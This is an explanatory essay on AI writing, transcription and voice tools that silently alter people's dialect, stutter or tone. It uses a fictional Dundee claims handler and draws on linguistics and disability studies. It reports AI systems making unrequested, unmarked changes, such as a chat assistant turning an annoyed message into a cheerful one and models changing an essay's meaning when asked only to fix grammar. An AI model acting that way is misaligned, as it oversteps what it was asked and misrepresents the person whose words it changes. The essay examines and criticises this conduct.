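# AI systems that change how people speak and write without being asked

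## What it means for an AI system to correct someone silently

An AI system corrects someone silently when it changes how they speak or write without being asked and without pointing out the change. Writing assistants, transcription tools and voice software all do this. Many of the changes affect a trait, meaning a lasting feature of how someone communicates, such as an accent, a dialect, a stutter or a blunt style, and they tend to move it towards a norm the person did not choose. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) describes the wider field, which covers any exchange between people in which software alters, extends or writes messages for one of them. Hancock, Naaman and Levy observed that the recipient commonly does not learn of the AI's part and presumably takes the words for the sender's own.

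Morag Bell, a fictional claims handler at an insurance company in Dundee, has a strong local accent and a mild stutter, and she writes as bluntly as she talks. In the morning she writes an email telling her manager that the holiday rota "needs sorted" by Friday, which is ordinary grammar in Scotland, and clicks a button marked "check spelling". The email that is sent says "needs to be sorted" and ends with a line she didn't write, hoping that the manager is well. At eleven she tells a meeting, "I d-d-don't think, um, I don't think that's right, maybe." The transcript reads "I don't think that's right." In the afternoon a voice filter on the claims line shifts her accent towards one that callers would find hard to place. At five a colleague sends her the wrong file, and she types "Wrong file again. Third time." into the office chat. The chat assistant, which her company set up to keep messages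 friendly, instead posts "Thanks for this! I think it may be an earlier version, could you check?"

Morag would notice the changes to the email if she reread it, but she doesn't. People who were in the meeting may remember how she spoke, but anyone who wasn't there and reads the transcript later has nothing to compare it with. Callers hear only the filtered version of her voice, which she never hears because her headset plays her own. She wanted to tell her colleague that she was annoyed, but he has no reason to think she is.

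### What the software does

The email and chat assistants run on language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, one short piece at a time. Developers then train it further on people's judgements of its answers, so that it follows instructions in a way people like. When it edits a draft, it usually writes out a new text with the draft as a guide, rather than swapping single words as an old spellchecker does. In any sentence, a more probable phrase can replace the writer's own. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) draws the same contrast between earlier tools, which applied rules, and current ones, which recast phrasing and compress or expand the content.

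A speech recogniser learns to turn sound into text from recordings with matching transcripts, so its output tends to resemble whatever the transcribers chose to write down. A verbatim transcript keeps everything the speaker said, including disfluencies (repetitions, prolongations, blocks and fillers), while an intended transcript keeps the message and drops the disfluencies. According to *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (2026), good intended transcripts are abundant, but verbatim ones with consistently marked disfluencies are scarce and costly. This imbalance probably helps explain why, in *UMAI* (2026), an unmodified current recogniser, Qwen3-ASR, caught only 22.9% of the 3,072 "uh"s and "um"s in a set of English recordings.

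Speech recognition is often followed by a formatting step. Microsoft's *Display text formatting with speech to text* shows "the time is six forty five p m" becoming "The time is 6:45 PM", a change few people would object to. The page's section on disfluency removal comes directly after the one on capitalization, and someone setting up a transcription service can easily assume that both affect only presentation.

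Synthetic speech, whether generated from text or converted from another person's live speech, as at Morag's company, has become hard to detect by ear. InternetUA's *ШІ навчився точно відтворювати місцеві акценти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report that relays The Wall Street Journal, describes a test by Neil Kirk, a psychologist at Abertay University in Dundee. Most of his 150 Scottish listeners took synthetic voices for human, and they did so more often when the voice had a Dundee accent. Listeners made this mistake much less often if Kirk had told them beforehand that AI could do Scottish accents. The test used wholly artificial voices, not filtered live ones, but Morag's callers will probably not notice the conversion unless somebody tells them.

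### Unrequested and undisclosed

A correction is unrequested if the person whose speech or writing it changes didn't ask for it, even if someone else chose the setting. Morag's employer bought the voice filter, but she didn't ask for it. The correction is also silent because she doesn't know what the filter changes, whereas she does know the greeting her employer tells her to read to callers.

A system points out a change by marking it where the person can find it, as tracked changes do in a word processor. A tool that returns a whole new text without marks leaves the person to work out what changed. Whether the audience should also learn of the change is a separate question, since a system could mark every edit for an employee without telling her manager.

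A change can be unrequested without being silent. Google turned on "assistive writing" by default when it brought the feature to business users of Google Docs. Northeastern University's *Google Docs’ AI-powered inclusive writing auto-correct now under fire* recounts that a word like "policemen" could prompt a suggestion to use something more neutral, which some people found irritating. They had not asked for the suggestions, but they could see and refuse them. Gmail's suggested replies are a subtler case. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes Cornell research that found the suggestions overly positive ("Sounds good!"), and raises the possibility that recipients answer in kind without knowing that AI was involved. This is influence, perhaps on a large scale, but not correction, because the sender picks from a visible list and the software doesn't alter anything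 she wrote.

Requested editing falls outside the definition, even if the changes are unmarked. If Morag tells an assistant to make a letter formal and it removes her dialect, it has done what she asked. The same goes for translation, which people request and which, as Hancock and colleagues note, often carries a disclaimer that a machine did it. But if a translator turned her rude English into polite Spanish, the politeness would be a change she hadn't requested.

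Autocorrect seems to meet both conditions when it turns "teh" into "the", since few people ask for each correction and it seldom draws attention to them. It is excluded here because the definition covers changes to "how a person speaks or writes", and "teh" is not how Morag writes. Her finger slipped, and she would fix the word herself if she saw it. Hancock and colleagues think it absurd to require people to disclose that a message has been autocorrected, and for "teh" they are surely right. "Needs sorted" is different because it is how she normally writes.

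An "um" from a tired speaker is a passing slip, while a repeated first sound from someone who stutters is part of how she talks. Clean-up software commonly removes both. Microsoft Research's *TrueText* (2016) listed stutters and repetitions with "um"s and "ah"s, and presented removing them as making the text "more closely reflect user intent". A speaker who stutters does intend the words, but only she can decide whether she also wants the stutter removed from the record, and plenty of people in her place might say yes.

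### When a small request brings a large change

In many real cases, people ask for some changes and may get others they didn't ask for. *Gemini for macOS adds new natural language capabilities* (Friedman and Zhou, 2026) describes a Google dictation feature that by default removes "ums" and "ahs" and catches mid-sentence corrections. A month later, Google's *Here's how to use intelligent dictation in Gemini for macOS* (2026) explained how to turn the feature on. Someone who turns on a tool advertised as producing "clean, polished text" has asked it to remove "um"s, but it is much less clear that she has asked it to remove anything else. A reviewer at Make Tech Easier illustrated a similar app, Wispr Flow, with the sentence "um I think we should maybe meet tomorrow afternoon, you know", which may come out as "We should meet tomorrow afternoon." This removes "I think" and "maybe" along with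 the fillers, so a tentative suggestion reads like a decision. Microsoft's *Fluid dictation*, for Windows, also corrects grammar as the user speaks, and a tool like that could mistake "needs sorted" for an error.

Such cases are best treated by separating the changes the user requested from those they didn't. Morag asked for a spelling check. If the assistant changed "recieve" to "receive", that was requested editing. The altered grammar and the friendly closing line were not requested, and because nothing marked them, they were silent corrections, even though they arrived in the same click. Unrequested changes can also go beyond style. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that models changed the meaning of essays even when told to edit only the grammar. In *Voice Under Revision*, three leading models of early 2026 rewrote 300 personal narratives,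 and an instruction to preserve the author's voice made the changes smaller but left their direction largely the same.

It takes judgement to tell which changes a request covers, because people rarely spell out what they do not want. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has an example close to Morag's. It says that a user who asks for better flow in an essay "likely doesn't want radical changes", so editing the substance would interpret the request too liberally. It also says that a model working on computer code should mention other bugs it notices without necessarily fixing them, which would be a good rule for prose too. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in a version from October 2025 that the company has since replaced, said the assistant should "never overstep" by pursuing goals that the instructions neither stated nor logically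 required. The experiments suggest that models have often not behaved as developers say they want them to.

A writer who sees the new text and sends it anyway has accepted the finished text, but has not necessarily agreed to each change in it. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot to use as they liked. Those who relied on it heavily rated their essays as less creative, and much less in their own voice, than people who wrote without it. They were about as satisfied with the result, although they did not report finding the writing easier. So people may well accept a loss of voice, at least in a paid online study where the essay has no consequences for them. They might respond differently when writing to a landlord or a sister. The ratings also don't show whether the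 writers could have said which words had changed.

### The person, the customer and the audience

Three parties have a stake in a change, and their interests can differ: the person whose words the system changes, the customer who bought or configured the system, and the audience that reads or hears the result. The person and the customer are the same when someone installs an app on her own phone, but they are usually different at work.

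The customer often controls whether a system makes corrections. Microsoft's speech service makes the TrueText option a setting in the program's code, so the developer chooses it, and the speaker can choose only if the developer lets her. Speechmatics, another supplier of speech recognition, leaves disfluency removal off unless the customer turns it on. The technology therefore doesn't determine the default, which is what a system does when the user has given no instruction. With language models, the customer can influence corrections through a product's standing instructions. Digital Content Next (2026), reporting on research from the University of Oxford and the Hasso Plattner Institute, notes that these instructions can affect the outcome when AI edits one person's message before another sees it.

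Anthropic divides people up in a similar way. "Operators" build products on its models, "users" talk to those products, and "non-principal humans" take part without giving the model instructions, such as the other party in a conversation it translates. The model is meant to consider this last group's interests but does not act on their behalf. The scheme suits a private chat, but it fits a recorded meeting badly because when somebody else runs the transcriber, Morag is neither operator nor user, even though the words being changed are hers. A designer who consults only the people who give instructions will not consult her.

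The audience may benefit, as when a caller follows Morag's directions at the first attempt, but it may also draw false conclusions about her. Sometimes the audience's own software makes the change, as when a manager reads an AI summary of Morag's email. She can reread the email before sending it, but not the summary. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) had a model write an argument for a position on a five-step scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", then had the same model, in a fresh session, infer the position from the argument. Over 112 debate topics, none of the nine models recovered the original position more than 70% of the time with the default prompts. GPT-5.4 recovered strong views almost perfectly, but recovered a plain "agree" only about 15% of the time. The scoring is strict, since reading "agree" as "agree strongly" counts as a failure. A model also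 wrote every argument from scratch, so the figures do not show what happens to a person's own draft.

### Four questions to ask of any change

1. Was the change asked for? The request has to come from the person whose words change, and it has to stretch as far as the change did. Google's "Rambler", a feature of its Gboard keyboard that polishes dictated speech, is optional according to Android Authority's *Gboard is learning to turn your stream-of-consciousness rambling into polished text* (2026). Turning on an option like that is a request for the fillers to go, and perhaps for little more.

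2. Can the person see it? A marked edit passes and an unmarked rewrite mostly fails. Live tools are harder to check. Wispr Flow, as Make Tech Easier describes it, restructures the sentence before any text reaches the screen, so the user has only her memory of what she said to compare it with.

3. Whose norm does it follow? A browser extension called Just Not Sorry flagged "sorry" and "I think" in emails as words that weaken the message. It was aimed at women, and Hancock and colleagues object that it makes a brasher style the "right" one. Morag's chat assistant pushes the other way and puts an "I think" in. It would be hard to call either style neutral. When instructions were ambiguous, OpenAI's 2025 rules had the assistant assume that users want roughly what an "average, reasonable human being" wants. That is a sensible guess about whether somebody would like a bug fixed. It is a poor guide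 to how a woman from Dundee should sound, because the average person does not come from Dundee.

4. Who gains or loses by it? Tone has consequences. Hagedorn studied messages that people had revised on the advice of an AI writing assistant, and recipients of the original and revised versions differed in their impression of the sender and in how willing they were to make concessions. The three parties can come out differently, and so can the same person on different occasions. Morag may be glad that the minutes leave out her stutter and livid about the chat message, which is a reason to put this question to each system separately.

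## Telling an error from a variety of language

The assistant that changed Morag's "needs sorted" treated Scottish grammar as a typo. Many people who learned at school that English has one correct form would do the same.

### How one variety came to count as correct

The linguist James Milroy, who developed the idea with Lesley Milroy, describes standardising a language as making it uniform, much as manufacturers make plugs the same (*The Ideology of the Standard Language*, 2007). Where people say both "you were" and "you was", a standard admits only one, but the wish for uniformity gives no reason to prefer either. If "I seen it" had become standard, "I saw it" would now be the mistake. Standard forms tend to be those of people with social standing, so their prestige comes from their speakers rather than their grammar.

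Standard-language ideology is the belief that one variety of a language is correct and the others are faulty versions of it. People who hold this belief usually consider it common sense. As a result, Milroy points out, an employer who would never openly reject an applicant for her class or ethnic group may openly reject her for her grammar, which is often linked to both. He still sees uses for standards. More people understand a standard than understand any local dialect, and uniform wording is especially valuable in legal and commercial documents.

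Print comes close to being uniform, but speech does not. Rosina Lippi-Green's *The standard language myth* (1997) compares spoken standard American English to a unicorn, which most people could draw although nobody has seen one. Dictionaries define it as the English of "the educated", and an editor at Merriam-Webster told reporters that he established pronunciations by listening to talk shows, news and weather reports. Few people, educated or not, ever appear on these programs. Lippi-Green also describes a study in which Dennis Preston asked 76 young white people from southern Indiana to rank the American states, New York City and Washington DC by how correct their English was. They ranked Mississippi last, agreeing about it more closely than about anywhere else, and ranked their own part of the country high. The sample is small and local, but it suggests that people can hold firm views about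 where English is spoken correctly without having compared anyone's grammar.

A spellchecker has a fairly definite standard to check against, but software that offers a "neutral" accent has to use some group's accent as the neutral one.

### A dialect has its own rules

African American Language is the rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Some learn it as their first variety and others as a second, according to the *Survey chapter* in APiCS Online, an atlas of language structures. It differs somewhat from region to region. In the 1960s some American psychologists thought that Black children from poor neighbourhoods came to school with hardly any language. Carl Bereiter, who designed a preschool programme for them, gave "They mine" as an example of badly connected words.

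William Labov, a linguist whose team had studied the speech of young people in Harlem, showed in *Academic Ignorance and Black Intelligence* (1972) that speakers of African American Language leave out "is" or "are" only where standard English can shorten it. They say "They mine", where standard English allows "They're mine", but they don't say "That's what they", because standard English doesn't allow "That's what they're". A child who dropped verbs at random would sometimes say "That's what they". Labov added that Russian, Hungarian and Arabic also do without a verb in sentences like "They mine", and nobody calls those languages illogical.

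His argument gives designers a way to tell a dialect feature from an error. A dialect feature can appear only in certain contexts, and its speakers keep to those limits without ever having seen them written down. Breaking the rules of the standard language is therefore not enough to make a form an error, since the form may be following other rules.

### What "she be working late" means

Suppose someone writes to a manager about a colleague, "She be working late." In African American Language, this "be" marks a habit, so the sentence means that the colleague often works late, whether or not she is doing so now. To say she is working late now, the writer would put "She working late" or "She is working late".

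Green (2007), in *-ing as an Agreement Marker in African American English*, explains why speakers can drop "is" but not "be". The "is" in "Dee is running" adds nothing that the rest of the sentence doesn't supply, but the "be" in "Dee be running" shows that the running is habitual, and without it the sentence would be about a single run. In "She be telling people she eight", an example from APiCS Online's *Uses of the habitual marker*, the speaker keeps "be" and drops the "is" before "eight". The sentence means that she is always telling people she is eight.

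An assistant that "corrects" the message to "She is working late" turns a remark about the colleague's workload into one about this evening. The manager might have responded to the original by looking at staffing, but in response to the new version he might at most leave her a note for the morning. The new sentence may also be false when the old one was true, as it would be if she went home at four today. Because it is good standard English, the manager has no cue to ask what the sender meant.

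"She works late" is closer, but not quite the same. Green notes that "Bruce work on old Thunderbirds" can mean that he would or could work on these cars even if he never has, but "Bruce be working on old Thunderbirds" is true only if he does it from time to time. "She usually works late" is probably the best standard version, and an assistant will produce it only if it has recognised that "be" marks a habitual action.

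Children who grow up with the distinction readily hear it. An article from UMass Amherst describes an experiment in which Janice Jackson showed children a picture of Cookie Monster ill in bed with no cookies while Elmo ate some nearby. Asked "Who be eating cookies?", Black children tended to choose Cookie Monster and white children Elmo. When Jackson asked who *is* eating cookies, the Black children chose Elmo. The article gives no figures. The ability may also take time to develop. Green tested 25 children in a Louisiana programme on four questions about habits, and they got between 48% and 60% right.

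Language models have often made the same mistake as the white children, or a similar one. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which models routinely lost meaning and tone when converting texts between African American Language and mainstream English. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models tended to underuse the variety's grammatical features when they wrote in it. Training may add to the problem, since *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found biases against African American Language in reward models, which score an assistant's answers during training.

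### "Needs sorted"

Morag's phrase is a different case, because "the rota needs sorted" and "the rota needs to be sorted" mean the same thing. In Scottish English, "need" can take a participle directly, where standard English requires "to be sorted" or "sorting". People in Northern Ireland and parts of the American Midwest use this construction too. As Labov would have predicted, it has limits. It follows "need" and, for some speakers, "want" or "like", but not "have", so "the rota has sorted by Friday" sounds odd in Dundee as well as in London.

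Her manager got the same information about the rota after the assistant changed her phrase, but the change removed a sign of where she comes from, which she may or may not mind. A test that checked only for lost meaning would pass this correction without detecting that loss.

### Sorting a feature

A nonstandard form may be a slip, a dialect feature, a learner form or a choice of register (a style that suits the occasion), and each explanation needs its own evidence.

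| Verdict | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The form is rare in the person's other writing, and she changes it as soon as she sees it | "teh" |
| Dialect feature | She uses it regularly, others who speak her variety use it too, and it keeps to a rule | "she be working late" |
| Learner form | She is still learning the language, the people she is learning from don't use the form, and it fades as she learns | "Me got juice", from a small child |
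| Choice of register | She uses both forms, and the audience or occasion predicts which | "gonna" to a friend, "going to" in a report |

A system can start by checking the person's other writing, if she has agreed to let it. A form that appears once in fifty emails is probably a slip. If it appears every week, the next step is to find out whether other people use it, which linguists' atlases can help to show. *Invariant be as habitual marker*, an entry in the atlas eWAVE, lists the feature as pervasive in two varieties of English, moderately common in eight, extremely rare in eight and absent from fifty. A match shows only that the form exists somewhere. To call it a dialect feature in a particular message, one also has to know that the writer speaks one of those varieties.

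Atlas entries are also coarse. *DialectLLM* (2026) used eWAVE to generate dialogues in different Englishes, and many of the native linguists who checked them found the grammar too extreme or wrongly applied. A single rule for plural "you" covered "y'all", "youse" and "you guys", so the system put "y'all" where only "youse" would do. Somebody who speaks the variety should check the verdict. Leaving this to outsiders can do terrible harm. eCampusOntario's *Human Language and Language Science* recounts that a Black deaf man spent decades locked in an institution because the people who assessed him mistook his variety of sign language for incoherence.

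Learner forms can look much like dialect features. Bereiter had grouped "Me got juice" with "They mine", but Labov separated them. "They mine" follows an adult rule, whereas a child who says "Me got juice" hasn't yet learned when to use "I" and when to use "me". Change over time helps to tell the two apart, but it can mislead. In *Ebonics and Culturally Responsive Instruction*, the educator Lisa Delpit reports Sharon Nelson-Barber's study of Pima children, who are Native American. Up to third grade their English was closest to their teachers' standard, and by fourth grade it had moved towards the local dialect, though they could still speak in a more standard way. A system designed to treat movement towards the standard as progress would have recorded this as decline, but it looks more like the children were choosing whom to sound like.

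The setting in which someone collects the evidence also matters. Leon, an eight-year-old in Labov's study, answered an adult interviewer mostly with "Nope". When the interviewer came back with crisps and Leon's best friend, sat on the floor and brought up rude topics, the two boys talked so much that they kept interrupting each other. Morag's letters to the regulator likewise show only how she writes in a formal setting, so they are not enough to judge her English.

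### When the text cannot settle it

The same form can be standard in one variety of English, a learner form, or a typing mistake. "She write the book" is ordinary in African American Language, as the article from UMass Amherst notes, but a learner of English might also write it, as might a fast typist who misses an "s". "I eat already" is established Singaporean English for "I have eaten", but it would be a learner form if a beginner in Berlin wrote it. An assistant that changed it to "I already eat" would misinterpret both writers.

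Habitual "be" is easier to identify, though not always. Previlon, Rozet and colleagues (*Leveraging Syntactic Dependencies in Disambiguation*, 2024) built a classifier that uses the grammar around the word. A "be" after "would" or "gonna" is almost never habitual. A "be" straight after a pronoun and before a verb in "-ing" usually is, and so is one after "don't", except in commands. These cues, most of which linguists had described decades earlier, raised the F1 score by about 65 points over a simple model that used only neighbouring words. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a system misses cases or raises false alarms. But "be" in African American Language can also refer to the future ("It be October 15th before we can move in") or add emphasis ("New Haven be lit"). Previlon and colleagues could not separate these uses from the habitual one by sentence structure, so they counted them together.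 *Habitual be in American English* (2025) describes another construction, "if she just be's herself", that probably wasn't borrowed from African American Language.

Correction tools tend to have no category for usage that is standard in a dialect. One scheme in *Revisiting Classification Taxonomy for Grammatical Errors* (2025) has categories for subject-verb agreement errors and auxiliary verb errors, and a tool limited to those two would have to label "she be working late" as one or the other. Arabic offers a better model, perhaps because its speakers are used to having a written standard alongside regional dialects. *Enhancing Text Editing for Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) describes a separate spelling convention for the dialects, and earlier work in which correction towards that convention improved when the system identified the dialect first. An English tool could also identify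 the dialect first, and could display "not sure" when there is too little evidence and only the writer can settle the matter.

### The quarrel over "appropriate" English

Many teachers accept all of this and still teach the standard variety, because they consider a home variety legitimate but not appropriate for school or work. A writing assistant's offer to make a message "more professional" rests on much the same reasoning.

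Flores and Rosa (2015), in *Undoing Appropriateness*, argue that this does not address the real problem. They use the term "white listening subject" for a way of hearing, not any particular white person, that finds fault with the speech of racialised people whatever they say, even if they adopt every standard form. One of their examples is a teacher at a mostly Black high school in California who wanted her pupils to stop saying "he was, she was". The interviewer, H. Samy Alim, suggested that she meant "they was". She agreed, but then went back to complaining about "she was", which is standard English. Another example is Estela, a doctoral student in Spanish literature who grew up in Texas with both languages. Her professors ranked her Spanish below that of English speakers who had learned it as a second language, but could hardly say what was wrong with it.

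Two anecdotes can't show how common this is. The teacher may simply have been confused, and Estela's professors may have noticed something real that they couldn't name. But the general point has experimental support. An article in The Conversation cites Donald Rubin's finding that listeners can hear an accent just because they associate the voice with a face that looks foreign to them.

Delpit makes the best-known case on the other side, in a 1988 article that *Lisa Delpit on Power and Pedagogy* reprints in part. She argues that schools and workplaces reward the habits of the people who run them, including how they talk and write, and that middle-class children learn these codes at home. Other children need someone to teach them the rules explicitly, and to tell them that the rules are arbitrary and whose power they reflect. She quotes a Black doctoral student who was furious with a writing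 teacher for having the class edit one another's essays. He wanted "structure, the more formal language", and felt that the teacher was withholding it. Labov defended the vernacular, but he also thought that everyone has a right to learn the standard. So did the linguists who backed the school board in Oakland, California, when it proposed in 1996 to use pupils' knowledge of African American Language in teaching them standard English. John Rickford's *The Ebonics controversy in my backyard* records their resolution, which called the plan "linguistically and pedagogically sound".

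Flores and Rosa criticise Delpit by name, but much of the dispute comes from asking different questions. Delpit asks what will help a pupil who has to pass an exam or get a job. Flores and Rosa ask what would end the ranking of speakers, and they expressly set aside whether an individual should use standard forms to get by. Delpit's argument is strongest when the reader knows the writer only through the text, as with an exam script identified by a number. If the listener can see or guess who is speaking, Flores and Rosa have the stronger case, because the listener is reacting to more than the words. Both arguments apply to a job interview, so an applicant who uses the standard forms a grammar checker suggests cannot be sure they will be enough.

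Delpit's case also supports silent correction less than it may seem to, because she wants people to learn the code so that they can use it themselves. An assistant that quietly replaces Morag's grammar makes one email acceptable to one manager but leaves her no better prepared for the next interview. Delpit objects to holding pupils accountable for rules that nobody told them about, and a tool that applies such rules without showing them to the user prolongs that problem.

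Intelligibility is a separate reason for using the standard, and a good one when the audience would otherwise misunderstand. A manager who doesn't speak African American Language, for example, may well read "She be working late" as "She is working late". But intelligibility justifies only a change that keeps the meaning, such as "She usually works late". It doesn't justify changing "needs sorted", which everybody at an insurance company in Dundee understands. The Conversation also cites Janin Roessel's view that intelligibility can serve as a pretext for blaming speakers, and work by Murray Munro and Tracey Derwing showing that listeners can learn to follow unfamiliar accents. It is reasonable to expect a colleague to learn this, but less reasonable to expect it of a stranger on an emergency line.

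Some speakers want the standard form and need not explain why, and Flores and Rosa say they are not telling anyone to avoid it. But it would be a mistake for an assistant to infer this wish from a speaker's dialect, or to answer everyone in what it takes to be their own variety. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* cites interviews and experiments that count against both approaches. African American users found AI writing tools alienating both when the tools failed to recognise African American Language and when they imitated it, and telling a model to match a speaker's variety made its output more stereotyped.

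## Deciding whether a difference needs fixing

Labov's reasoning shows that "needs sorted" is not a mistake, but it doesn't apply to Morag's stutter. "D-d-don't" follows no grammar that she shares with other people, and she doesn't say it that way on purpose. Many people would conclude that something is wrong with her speech and that removing the stutter from a transcript helps her. Writers in disability studies, which treats disability as a social and political matter as well as a medical one, have argued over that conclusion for decades.

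### Two models of disability

The medical model of disability locates the problem in a person's body or mind and looks for a treatment. The social model locates it in how other people treat her and in surroundings they built without her in mind. *Feminist, Queer, Crip* (Kafer, 2013) gives the example of a wheelchair user who can't get around. Under the medical model, the problem is her impairment, so she needs treatment, and if that fails she must rely on friends and relatives to get her into buildings. Under the social model, the problem is the buildings, which an architect can alter.

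Suppose a bank's automated phone line hangs up whenever Morag blocks on her surname, meaning no sound comes out for a moment. She might want both speech therapy, which the medical model suggests, and a longer wait before the line hangs up, which the social model suggests. The longer wait would also help callers who need time to find their glasses.

Kafer stresses that people outside medicine use the medical model too. For her, people use it when they treat disability as purely a medical problem and take this for plain fact. A programmer who puts stutters on a list of faults to remove may never have met a speech therapist, and may not think of the list as a view about disability.

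### The critique of cure

In disability studies, cure is the aim of removing a bodily or mental difference, rather than changing the surroundings that make it a disadvantage. Eli Clare is a poet and activist whose hands shake and whose speech slurs. His *Brilliant Imperfection* treats cure as an ideology, a deeply held belief that bodies and minds considered broken need repair. He found it in fundraising appeals for muscular dystrophy, as he expected, but also in skin-lightening creams and in therapy meant to turn gay people straight. People have sold these last two as remedies, although dark skin and homosexuality were never illnesses.

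Clare is just as critical of stories about "overcoming". A billboard credited the actor Whoopi Goldberg with overcoming her dyslexia through hard work. He suggests that she may have become an actor because of her dyslexia, and asks how he could defeat his own "slurring tongue" even if he wanted to. He calls overcoming "cure's backup plan". Software that tidies speech is another backup, since it removes the difference from what the audience hears or reads without changing the speaker.

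The literary scholar Robert McRuer calls the pressure behind such stories compulsory able-bodiedness, adapting Adrienne Rich's phrase "compulsory heterosexuality". *Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a socially enforced expectation that people will conform to an ideal of the able body and mind or risk being marginalized. Morag may feel this pressure even if her employer never asks her to hide her stutter. If the minutes always show everyone speaking fluently, she may start to feel that she is the only one who doesn't.

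Kafer examines how people picture the future. When she proposed a paper on cultural approaches to disability, a professor patted her on the arm and urged her to "heal". She describes a "curative imaginary", a way of thinking that expects disability to lead to intervention and can't conceive of anything else. Someone who thinks this way will ask how soon a disabled person will recover but seldom consider what she needs this week. Kafer chose the word "curative" to make clear that she was not criticising individuals who want a particular treatment.

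Ashley Shew, a philosopher of technology who is an amputee and hard of hearing, coined "technoableism" for a related belief. In *Ask Disabled People What They Want. It's Not Always Technology*, she defines it as a faith in technology that treats eliminating disability as a good goal, often while claiming to empower disabled people. She tells of a friend, Jill, who had a van with a working wheelchair lift but missed an event on a football day because someone had parked in the space the lift needed. Neither the apartment complex nor the police would move the car.

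Shew prefers to think of devices as "tools that are useful sometimes", a phrase she takes from Jen Lee Reeves. She told Kinross in *What needs fixing?* that she stopped wearing her hearing aids in 2020, partly because she could turn up the volume in online meetings. Audiologists advise wearing them nearly all day. The equivalent in speech software would be a filter that Morag can switch on for one call and off for the next.

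### Oralism and cochlear implants

In 1880 an international congress of educators in Milan voted to favor speech over signing in teaching deaf children. Over the following decades many schools banned signing and trained children to lip-read and talk, an approach known as oralism. Its supporters generally meant well. They thought speech would help deaf children take part in a mostly hearing society.

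They also wrongly thought that signing was a poor substitute for language. Tang and colleagues recount that in the 1960s William Stokoe gave linguistic evidence that American Sign Language has its own structure and vocabulary. By then the mistake had harmed generations of children. A child who could learn little speech from watching lips, and whose school forbade her to sign, might grow up without full command of any language. Bereiter made a similar but less harmful error when he took "They mine" for a lack of grammar.

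Tang and colleagues contrast this with Martha's Vineyard, an American island where hearing residents also used sign language. There, someone who couldn't sign was the one who seemed disabled.

The cochlear implant is a harder case, because it gives many deaf people useful access to sound. A surgeon places electrodes in the inner ear, where they stimulate the hearing nerve directly. American regulators approved implants for children in 1990. The National Association of the Deaf, an organisation run by deaf people, condemned the decision the next year, but by 2000 it respected parents' informed choice of an implant.

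Critics objected that hearing parents, advised by doctors who saw deafness only as a loss, were making a permanent decision for a child who might have grown up happily in a signing community. Defenders answered that waiting is also a decision. Young children learn spoken language most easily, so a child who waits until she can consent loses much of the benefit. The point about timing is hard to deny, but it supports giving implants early, not withholding sign language. A child can have both if her family learns to sign. The poet Jillian Weise, whom Shew quotes, doubts that many will: "It would be an affront to ask the hearing to learn sign language."

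Unlike sign language, an implant also makes its user dependent on a manufacturer. In *Symposium Introduction*, Shew describes a child in India who received an implant at four through a government programme. The company later stopped servicing that model and required an upgrade, which the programme didn't cover and the family couldn't afford.

A transcription company faces no such deadline, so it doesn't have to decide for Morag. She is an adult, so the company can ask her, and it can keep both versions of what she said.

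### Disabled people who want relief

In his first book of essays, *Exile and Pride* (1999), Clare fiercely opposed cure. In Clare and Lau's *Brilliant Imperfection*, an interview that shares its title with his later book, he recalls that disabled people "called out" this position and that their criticism partly inspired him to write again. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, a collection of responses to the later book, quotes his account of one such moment. He was on stage attacking Christopher Reeve, the paralysed actor who campaigned for a cure, when he saw a friend who had survived cancer at the back of the room. He realised he had no idea what cure meant to her.

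Clare also quotes an activist who agreed that disabled people's bodies are not wrong or broken, but said that her "chronic fatiguing hell pain" was not a healthy variation. Karen Hanna, a contributor with rheumatoid arthritis, had been writing "What about me?" in the margins until she reached that passage. Clare, who says medical technology is the reason he is alive, takes a position he calls "the messy middle", neither accepting cure wholesale nor rejecting it. Cartwright (2017), in *Review of Brilliant Imperfection*, also reads him as criticising an ideology without condemning medical treatment outright, but wanted more on ideas of cure outside white Western medicine.

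*On the Impossible*, an essay that draws on its author's chronic pain and depression, argues that opponents of cure imagine a naturally impaired person who has come to terms with her condition, and that this image excludes everyone who can't. In effect, these opponents have set a new norm that some disabled people fail to meet.

The British sociologist Tom Shakespeare, who has restricted growth, made the best-known case against a strong social model in *Disability Rights and Wrongs* (2006). In that model, "impairment" is the limit in the body and "disability" is the exclusion that society adds. Shakespeare argued that the two are too entangled to separate, and that both society and people's own bodies disable them. A ramp, for example, does not relieve pain. He also doubted that anyone could build a world without barriers, since a change that helps one person may hinder another. Tang and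 colleagues describe such a conflict in video meetings, where a deaf participant may need to see people's faces while a blind colleague may want privacy from the camera.

Mike Oliver, who named the social model, defended it as a practical tool for removing barriers and said he never meant it as a complete theory of disabled people's lives. That is a fair answer about pain, but it means that the model alone isn't enough to decide whether a particular person needs treatment. Kafer rejects the sharp distinction between impairment and disability. Under her "political/relational" model, someone can want a cure for chronic pain and still count herself among disabled people. Kafer admits that she does not want to become more disabled than she is.

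Critics of cure can answer these objections without telling people in pain to put up with it. Syndicate quotes the writer Sunaura Taylor, who accepts that many people want cures and that some suffer a great deal, but challenges the assumption that cure is the only reasonable response to disability. Dominick Evans, a friend of the activist Alice Wong, similarly says that fighting the "cure mentality" means fighting the idea that disabled people are worth less without a cure.

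### Who may choose a change

People may choose to change a trait that isn't a defect, just as they dye brown hair though there is nothing wrong with it. If Morag wants therapy, or a filter that smooths her speech on calls, she doesn't have to agree first that her stutter is a fault.

Pressure from other people complicates Morag's choice. When Alice Wong, who has muscular dystrophy, was eleven, her mother took her to a religious retreat in the hope of healing her. Wong now thinks that most of her wish for a cure came from inaccessible places, isolation and discrimination, though she also had pain and exhaustion that anyone would want to escape. If callers keep hanging up on Morag, she too may want a filter more because of the callers than because of her stutter.

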